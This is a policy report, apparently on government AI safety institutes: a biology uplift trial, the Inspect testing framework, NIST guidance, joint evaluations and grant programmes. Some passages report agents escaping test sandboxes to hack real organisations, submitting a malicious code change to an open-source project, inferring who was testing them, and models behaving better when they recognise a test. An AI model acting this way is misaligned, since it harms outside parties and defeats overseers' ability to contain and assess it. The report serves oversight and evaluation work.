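### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. The trial shows why these studies matter and how they can disappoint. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they tried to carry out harmless versions of the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

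The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' extra safety filters were off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

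| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first difference could easily be chance. The second narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance and the third met it, though the third leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions. The AI group also generally got further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

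The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance, a trial with the same success rate in the internet group would need about 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

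The researchers then combined the results across tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the AI models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

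One common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits that explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one comparison, a 2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

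If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models may already help beginners more. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, so they were out of date almost as soon as they were published. The eight weeks of laboratory work alone would also exceed the 30 days that the American testing framework allows. An institute could repeat the same trial regularly so that governments could at least see the trend.

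### Could universities or companies do this instead?

No AI safety institute ran or funded the biology trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with funding from Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. Staff from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped design and run it.

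To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and finished their statistical analysis plan before learning who was in which group. The funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. Even so, AI companies benefit when a trial finds no significant effect, and small trials usually find none. A government has no product to defend and could pay for a trial with 800 people.

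Universities don't sell chatbots either, and they can run large online experiments. Four of the five institutions in the persuasion study were universities, and one of its two lead authors worked at the London School of Economics. At £3 for each of its 76,977 participants, the study would have cost about £230,000, which a university team could raise with a good grant. So AISI's advantage in online studies is fairly small. It has its own engineers and computing power, and it can start a study without waiting months for a funder's decision.

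The institutes' advantage is greater in studies that need people's time. The 153 participants in the biology trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the more than 91,000 conversations in the persuasion study took about 13,700 hours. Most universities would find it difficult to pay for a laboratory trial five times larger, or a companionship study lasting a year. Academics also get little credit for repeating the same experiment on each new model, though governments need that repetition to spot a change.

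Companies have records of how people use chatbots, which neither universities nor institutes can produce. They can see who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day, and they could test a small design change on millions of users without paying any of them. But they also have commercial reasons to avoid looking for harm, or to keep quiet about any they find. The best arrangement would be for companies to give an institute access to anonymised records and let the institute decide what to study and publish. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers research on how society copes with AI and might be one way to do this.

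Such data would also compensate for the weaknesses of paid samples. People on Prolific are used to following instructions on a screen, and few studies track them for more than a month. Survey companies also can't correct a sample for willingness to talk to a chatbot for money as easily as they can for age or education.

### Should a government study persuasion?

A government that learns how to change its citizens' political opinions could use that knowledge on them. AISI's researchers trained AI systems to be as persuasive as possible on subjects such as immigration and taxation, where ministers want public support. There is no sign that anyone in government has misused the results, but citizens have good reason to want stronger protection than a promise not to misuse them.

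The study by Hackenburg and colleagues included some safeguards. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did an internal board at AISI. All the participants gave informed consent, and the chatbots defended positions from both sides of politics. The researchers also registered their plans in advance and published their code. Publishing the work keeps the government from having a secret advantage, but it also helps propagandists copy the method.

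Ethics review is harder for studies of AI companionship, because testing whether a chatbot causes dependence means giving it to people who might become dependent. Longer studies are more informative but also riskier for participants. A review board can require researchers to exclude vulnerable people, check on participants during the study and stop early if they are getting worse. But excluding vulnerable people removes those most likely to be harmed, so the study may make the chatbot look safer than it is.

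Public trust also depends on who reviews the work. An outside ethics committee can refuse a study that a minister wants, but a board inside AISI ultimately answers to the minister's own government. For research on political opinion, AISI should keep working with universities even when it could run the experiment alone, and should let the universities hold any models trained specifically to persuade.

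## What test software and methods do the institutes share?

The institutes share free software for running tests, written guidance on how to test well, and lessons from their joint tests. The software is probably the most valuable, because other evaluators have adopted it and would otherwise have had to build their own. The guidance is sensible, but the institutes publish it slowly and nobody has to follow it.

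### Why evaluators underinvest in tools

Suppose ten organisations test AI models, and each could build a basic testing tool for £300,000. A better tool that suited all of them would cost £1 million to build, plus £20,000 for each of the other nine to learn. Building ten basic tools would cost £3 million in total, while building and sharing the better one would cost £1.18 million. But the organisation that built the better tool would spend £700,000 more than it would on a basic one, so none would volunteer. A publicly funded institute can build it because it can count the other organisations' savings as a benefit of its work.

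A company could sell the tool instead, as companies already do with software for monitoring AI products after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast-growing market for that software. But far fewer organisations need to test whether a model can take over a simulated network, and those that do want to read and change the code. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes much of the necessary infrastructure as "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation".

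### How Inspect works

AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in spring 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most evaluations have in common, so a researcher only has to write the parts specific to their test.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can find a password that somebody has left on a computer. In Inspect, the test has six parts:

1. The dataset contains the tasks. Each one has an input, here an instruction to find the password and report it, and a target, the correct answer "heron-42". A full dataset might have 50 tasks with passwords in different places.
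2. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the question once and takes the reply. This test needs one that lets the model act, see the result and act again until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens.
3. The tools are what the model can use. Here it gets a command line.
4. The isolated environment, or sandbox, is a disposable virtual computer on which the researcher has put the password file. The model's commands run there, so if it deletes everything, it destroys only the copy.
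5. The scorer compares the answer with the target. It can look for an exact match, or a second model can grade longer answers against written criteria.
6. The log records the model's messages, commands and results, along with the settings and the score.

When the test runs, the model might list the files, open notes.txt and find nothing useful. It then searches every file for the word "password", finds "heron-42" in an old settings file and submits it. The scorer marks the answer correct, and Inspect starts the next task with a fresh sandbox.

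The parts are separate, so the researcher can change one and keep the rest. The researcher can swap the model to compare models on identical tasks, or change the solver to see how much of a low score was due to poor elicitation.

If the model submitted "heron42", an exact-match scorer would fail it for a missing hyphen. If the researcher had accidentally left the answer key in the sandbox, the model could pass without searching. Anyone who reads the log can spot both mistakes.

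### Who uses it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own framework. It told UK AISI that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. UK AISI says that other government institutions use Inspect and its sandboxing software, and that companies use it too, though its announcement doesn't name any AI developers.

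More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. These numbers measure activity better than benefit, and AISI chose which testimonials to publish. But Apollo's decision to switch to Inspect is strong evidence of benefit, since it gave up a tool that already worked.

AISI has also released more specialised tools, listed among its updates. ControlArena is for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Scout and Transect help people analyse long records of what an agent did. The optstop tool saves computing power by ending a test's runs once the estimate is precise enough.

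In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure around a test. It has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework itself, which is Inspect.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect covers the link to companies' models, including records of who used them and what it cost.
- Run covers researchers' computers, data and access to computing power.
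- Scale covers running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

The Playbook links to code where AISI has released it. A small evaluator can use one of its five layers, and a new institute could use all five as a plan for what AISI calls "building their own AISI".

### What NIST's guidance asks evaluators to do

Even with good software, evaluators can choose the wrong test or misreport the result. CAISI addressed this in a January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another model marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices fall into three groups: defining what to learn and choosing benchmarks that fit, implementing and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

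In July 2026, the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned this into more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its members recommend dividing a benchmark's questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with a few questions (2 to 5, for example), use 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

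The separate sets are needed because trying many prompts and keeping the best score exaggerates a model's ability. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the best prompt will look 5 to 6 points better than it is, on average. Testing that prompt on new questions removes this bias.

Using some questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the evaluator might have only 25 left for the final score, and a result of 50% would have a standard error of 10 points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. For a small benchmark, an evaluator should probably use fewer questions for tuning or write more questions.

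NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, covers monitoring after release, when real users do things that no tester thought of. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring. If a hospital used a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, for example, it would check whether:

- the summaries were still accurate (functionality);
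- the service stayed available (operations);
- doctors could understand and properly use the summaries (human factors);
- attackers could manipulate the system (security);
- the hospital was following privacy law (compliance);
- the system had wider effects on people's welfare (large-scale impacts).

AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is more a research agenda than a manual, so it doesn't tell the hospital how to carry out these checks. It mainly records what experts said was missing, such as trusted methods and a clear place to report a model's bad behaviour. Existing databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so their figures are hard to combine.

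The most practical guidance is the set of incident practices that CAISI published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Before running a hacking test, an evaluator should give the agent only the access it needs, state the limits of the task, and use disposable machines where possible. If the agent needs the internet, the evaluator should allow only listed sites and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. NIST and the other agencies tell evaluators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Evaluators should therefore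 attack their own controls first, hold drills and build a way to stop an agent quickly.

If something goes wrong, the evaluator should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down and check the containment before starting again. It should also inform the government, the public and anyone affected. The agencies define near-misses as well as incidents, so that organisations can learn from an agent that almost escaped containment.

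Government testers need this advice too. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that an agent in one of its tests had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The institute had disabled the model's usual filters for the test, so it depended more on containment than a company using the public version would.

### Joint tests across languages and laboratories

The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger exercise on whether safeguards work in different languages. In July 2025, members tested AI agents.

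For the language exercise, the institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the models that graded the answers varied too.

The second result makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose a model appears to refuse 90% of harmful requests in English but 80% in Telugu. The safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, but the marking model may also have misclassified some refusals, or a clumsy translation may have made harmful requests look harmless. Only people who read Telugu can distinguish between these explanations. A network of governments can find such people more easily than most private evaluators can, and companies have little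 commercial reason to pay for careful tests in smaller languages.

The agent exercise had two strands. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models as agents and two others as judges. The UK led the hacking tests, which only three members ran, including the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise aimed to find problems with the methods, so the scores mattered less.

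*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that human annotators could see the judge models' verdicts when they marked the agents' behaviour. This weakens the check on the judges, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen, so the humans and the models may have agreed more than they would have independently. A future exercise could hide the verdicts from half the annotators and measure the difference in agreement.

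Even with the same questions in the same language, two laboratories can get different scores from what looks like the same model. The network's July 2026 guidance gives several reasons:

- Hosting companies may run a compressed version of the model, or limit how much text it can process at once.
- A laboratory that hosts the model itself may format its prompts incorrectly.
- Answers can vary even when the evaluator turns off deliberate randomness, partly because of how the provider groups requests.

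The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends repeating each question and recording the exact model version, provider, settings and test code. It also suggests running a few questions first and investigating large differences from published scores, including the developer's own. This is a good way to catch a badly hosted model, but evaluators who look for faults only when their score is lower than the developer's will tend to bias their results towards the developer's. They should investigate surprisingly high scores just as carefully.

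The joint exercises seem to have stopped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the roles that institutes played in them, found none published after July 2025. The United States didn't take part in the July 2025 exercise. The network still meets, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 gathering in Seoul and several papers by members. In one, the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding dangerous material. But only another joint test can show whether two laboratories get different results from the same instructions.

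### Two routes to users

CAISI has made two agreements that could spread its methods beyond specialist evaluators. One is a March 2026 memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help agencies test systems in their real work, before adopting them and while using them.

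The memorandum could matter more than another guidance document because the federal government is a large customer. If agencies refused to buy a model without results in a standard form, developers would have a commercial reason to produce those results. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to do this. It commits CAISI to help with methods, and the agencies still decide what to buy.

The other agreement is with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without revealing it. NIST describes the agreement as a collaborative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Software like OpenMined's could help with a common problem in testing, where the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its secret questions and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. In principle, a secure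 system can run the questions on the model and release only the score. But the evaluator then can't check the full log for cheating and faulty tasks, only any parts that both sides agree to release.

### Maintenance and shared blind spots

Free software still costs money to maintain after its release, because companies change how outsiders connect to their models, new agents need new tools, and old benchmarks become too easy. Inspect's users have an incentive to leave this work to others, just as the ten organisations had an incentive to let others build the software. Outside contributors help, but somebody has to check their code, because a mistake in a widely used scorer could affect hundreds of results.

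Security also needs constant maintenance. AISI published the Playbook about six weeks before its July incident, and in October it described security changes it had since made to its own tests. Organisations that copied parts of the June version should check whether they need the same changes.

Evaluators that share a tool are also likely to miss the same faults. Suppose five evaluators use independent tools, each with a 10% chance of missing a particular fault. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same tool, the chance is 1 in 10. Real tools are never fully independent, because their developers copy ideas from one another, but Apollo's switch to Inspect still removed one separate check.

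Models may also learn to recognise a popular framework, since its code and many of its tests are public and can end up in training data. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. The risk extends beyond public code. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

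Evaluators can keep most of the benefits of sharing without all using the same test. A common log format lets them compare and check one another's work. Using different sandboxes, private tasks and separately written scorers reduces the chance that they all make the same mistake. For important results, one team could rerun a sample of tasks in another framework, such as Singapore's Moonshot.

### Slow, voluntary guidance

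NIST published AI 800-4 in March 2026, ten months after CAISI's monitoring workshops of April and May 2025. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of hacking task that models can complete would have more than quadrupled in that time. The network's July guidance on automated tests still linked to the draft of AI 800-2, which had been released six months earlier. The guidance leaves out most tests of agents, safeguards and models' tendencies, the tests evaluators find hardest. The network's members plan to cover agents next.

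Some of the delay is useful. Researchers sent CAISI their findings on the reliability of agents during the comment period on AI 800-2, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). But public comment suits settled questions of measurement better than fast-moving security problems, for which a short, versioned document like the October incident practices is a better model. CAISI and its partners labelled the practices version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details.

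Speed won't help if developers ignore the advice. The incident practices are voluntary, including those on notifying the government and working with outside auditors. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

Some of the same ideas have more force in Europe, where the code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, CAISI could at least show which developers follow its guidance by publishing a one-page checklist for each document and asking every developer it works with to publish a completed copy with each new model.

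## What can the institutes achieve by funding outside researchers?

Grants let an institute get research from people who would never join the civil service, including mathematicians and economists who are new to AI safety. AISI has announced three grant programmes since 2024, worth about £36 million including partners' money. The programmes' main weaknesses are short projects, payment in arrears and uncertainty about the next round of funding. Most of the evidence comes from Britain because CAISI's six tasks don't include giving grants.

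### AISI's three grant programmes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million | £5 million | over £15 million, then £27 million |
| Size of each grant | up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Number of grants | 20 | enough money for 25 to 100 | 60 |

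The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids. AISI announced them at the Seoul summit and ran them with two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the funding was planned to rise to £8.5 million. The first £4 million would cover 20 grants of the maximum size. Each grant was meant to last 12 months, according to a notice from a data science centre at Cambridge University, C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*. By June 2025, about a year after the summit, AISI had chosen the 20 projects and their teams had started work.

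AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, and SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its size at £5 million. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for money to study safeguards, control, alignment or societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* listed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks for improving the proposal and up to four weeks for a decision, so applicants could expect an answer within about ten weeks.

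The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 after judging short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and "actionability", meaning whether anyone could use the results.

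Each shortlisted team then worked on a full proposal with an AISI researcher, known as a research sponsor. Sponsors didn't sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, because they might have favoured those they had helped to write. A selection board made the decisions. About one in thirteen applicants received a grant, and the average grant was about £450,000.

The selection took longer than planned. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* listed an application deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled decisions for 5 to 19 November. The government announced the awards on 19 February 2026, 23 weeks after the deadline, although applicants may have heard sooner.

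### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

AISI leads the project, and companies, charities and other public bodies contribute. The British government's announcements give amounts for only two of these partners. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic is also providing computing power. Microsoft's contribution is undisclosed, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*.

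The other public partners are the Canadian and Australian institutes, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The philanthropic and investment partners are Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant. Some private funders may invest in for-profit applicants in return for shares.

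### What can a state funder add?

A government programme can attract people from fields that AI companies have little reason to hire from. One such field is complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Some of its best-known results concern interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful machine and can catch nearly all its false answers. People will have a similar problem when they supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

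OpenAI gives much the same reason for contributing. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of computing power, but that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual and theoretical work.

Three of the funded projects give an idea of the range:

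- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of writing rules that lead self-interested people to behave well. They plan to study what an AI system should remember or forget. In principle, an overseer could ask a system the same question twice, wipe its memory in between and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers during training. With existing optimisers, researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a model will end up with. The new one should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.
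- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

AISI also published a list of research problems before it chose whom to fund. Its staff wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that they had deliberately concentrated on areas they think the safety community "currently underrates". The list can help an economist find a suitable problem without first spending a year learning the field, and the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants can use it too.

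Computing credits help academics test ideas at a scale that universities rarely pay for. If AWS's £5 million were split evenly among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. Theorists may need credits too. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit, plans to buy a lot of computing power for AI systems that do part of the theoretical reasoning, so a grant that covers only a mathematician's salary may soon be too small.

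Private funders can also reach these fields. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety and complexity theory. However, a state programme probably influences universities more, because competitive public grants can help academics win jobs and promotions. Regular government funding for alignment also gives a university a much stronger reason to hire people who work on it than a single round of grants does.

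### Where government money is awkward

A state could in theory fund research for longer than anyone else, but AISI's own grants have been short. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The directly funded projects were probably shorter because the government's financial year ends on 31 March, so a project that started in early December would have had about four months to spend that year's money.

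Four months is barely enough time to hire someone. One applicant asked how teams could recruit researchers if projects had to start about two weeks after the agreement. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their plans, and it accepted later starts where necessary. It would pay PhD students for work on a project, but not fund a whole four-year PhD.

AISI normally reimburses a team's spending monthly, after the team has reported on its milestones. A nonprofit with a one-year grant of £600,000 would have to cover about £50,000 a month before AISI repaid it. A large university could do this easily, but a new nonprofit might be unable to start. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

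British subsidy rules may make an organisation that sells goods or services ineligible for Alignment Project funding if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three financial years. That limit is less than a third of the project's normal maximum grant. The rules generally don't apply to universities and nonprofits. Researchers anywhere could apply if their organisation passed financial and legal checks, although public research money is often restricted by nationality. The winners came from only eight countries.

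The largest problem is that nobody can rely on another round of grants. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. In October ministers promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, which could include grants but doesn't guarantee any.

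### Canada's alternative

Canada runs much of its institute's research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which handles projects that academics propose and lead. The National Research Council, a federal agency with its own laboratories, handles work that the government directs.

CIFAR already had staff, review panels and relationships with universities, so Canada didn't have to build a grants office inside a new institute. It also has a good record of funding unfashionable research. In 2004 it began funding Geoffrey Hinton's programme on neural networks, when few computer scientists thought the approach promising. An organisation outside government can keep a programme like that going for years if ministers keep funding it.

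Funding research through a separate organisation weakens the connection between grantees and the institute's testers. AISI's research sponsors can tell grantees, at least in general terms, which problems they meet when they test unreleased models, and they can use the results themselves. Canada's institute has to arrange those conversations across two organisations. Britain could combine the two approaches by giving an outside funder several years' money for an alignment programme while AISI's staff continued to write the problem list and advise the teams.

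### Are philanthropists faster and bigger?

| | Total | Each grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | £50,000 to £1 million | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline planned, 23 weeks to the public announcement |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | $160 million | 6 weeks from the first conversation |
| Astralis Foundation's call for proposals | about $10 million | mostly $100,000 to $2 million | 8 weeks promised |

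In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed up to $160 million to Resolution, which had been set up the month before. It was the largest technical AI safety grant the funder had made, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a basic grant of $108 million, with the other $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The basic grant alone is three times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

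The six weeks aren't directly comparable with AISI's timetable, because Coefficient Giving was considering one organisation and AISI had over 800 applications. The call in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a closer match, though it funds work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Astralis promised final decisions within 8 weeks, about what AISI had planned. So an open government competition can be scheduled to run nearly as fast as a philanthropic one, but AISI seems to have had trouble keeping to its schedule.

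Average grant sizes are also similar. The AI Safety Fund, run by the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, gave 11 recipients more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Alignment Project's average is about $600,000.

AISI can no longer expect to be the field's biggest funder. It can still divide its grants among 60 teams with different ideas, while Resolution is building one large group with a shared approach. Funding a range of ideas is a useful hedge when nobody knows which will work. But Resolution offers salaries well above academic ones, and it may hire some of the theorists AISI hoped to support in universities.

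### Does company money tilt the research?

OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and three other AI or cloud companies contribute. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid subjects that would embarrass these companies, such as whether a developer's published safety claims are true. AISI might also leave such subjects off its problem list without anyone asking it to. Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reported that some people in the industry worry about relying too much on international technology companies.

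OpenAI replies that its money doesn't influence selection and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing supports this, since the company joined publicly in February 2026, months after the deadline for full proposals. The three example projects also don't look like work that OpenAI would have commissioned for its next product.

AISI's rules are less reassuring because some funders may apply "additional scoring methodologies" to applications, and any limits on publication depend partly on who is paying. Neither rule is evidence that a company has interfered, and a charity that funds only certain subjects might need its own scoring. But outsiders can't tell which funder paid for which project or whether it used its own criteria. AISI could publish both facts for every grant and refuse money from any company that wants a say over publication.

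Advisers could be a source of bias, as well as companies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received a grant. AISI's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so he may have had no part in the decision. It would help if AISI confirmed this.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

The Challenge Fund asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and reviewers can't easily check it. The Alignment Project's examples probably differ a good deal in how much they needed the funding. LawZero already existed to do this kind of work and might have developed Scientist AI without AISI, perhaps more slowly. Silverstein already had her optimiser, but may not have been able to test it at a useful scale without the funding. Bergemann and Morris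 had plenty of other economics to work on, so their project probably depended most on the programme.

AISI could measure the effect of its grants by following the 41 shortlisted teams that it didn't fund. Suppose that 54 of the 60 funded teams finish their projects, and that 20 of the 41 others finish theirs with other funding. If the funded teams would have finished at the same rate without AISI, about 29 of their projects would have happened anyway. The grants would then have caused about 25 projects, at a cost of £1.1 million each. Counting all 54 finished projects would put the cost at £500,000 each.

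Even 25 might be too high, because the panel presumably chose the better proposals, which would also have found other funders more easily. A fairer comparison would use only teams just above and just below the cut-off. Better still, AISI could choose at random among proposals that the panel rates equally. One round has too few borderline cases for a precise answer, but AISI could combine several rounds.

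A count of finished projects also doesn't show whether the funding brought new people into the field. If the aim is to attract economists and complexity theorists, AISI should record how many grantees had published on alignment before, and check whether the newcomers are still working on it two years after their funding ends. Projects that started around February 2026 and last up to 24 months will run until early 2028, so AISI won't have full results before 2030. It can already ask the rejected teams what they are doing.

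## How far do pay, hiring and computing power limit the institutes?

CAISI is short of money. Congress gives it about $10 million a year, which pays for fewer than 30 people. AISI gets nearly six times as much, and its harder problems are keeping senior researchers and getting foreign ones cleared for secret work. Neither institute can realistically train a frontier model.

### Budgets and staff

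Some published figures for the institutes cover one year and others cover several, so comparisons are often misleading.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AISI, £66 million | One financial year |
| AISI, £360 million | Total government backing over several years |
| AISI, £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026, for an unstated period |
| CAISI, $10 million | Congress's funding for the 2026 financial year |
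| CAISI, $15 million | The same $10 million plus half of a two-year loan |
| CAISI, $27 million | The president's request for the 2027 financial year |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its annual budget at £66 million (about $88 million), nearly six times CAISI's $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the same ratio. In May 2026, The Star compared £360 million for AISI (about $480 million at the same exchange rate) with $10 million for CAISI, which makes AISI look 48 times richer.

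HM Treasury didn't say how many years the extra £120 million covers. If it covers three years and the existing £66 million a year continues, AISI will have £106 million a year.

CAISI's budget appears as both $10 million and $15 million because the higher figure includes part of a loan, according to the think tank Institute for Progress. On top of $10 million from Congress, CAISI received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. It spread the loan over the 2025 and 2026 financial years, which added about $5 million a year until the 2026 financial year ended on 30 September. The $10 million from Congress was part of $55 million for AI research at NIST, whose whole budget was $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

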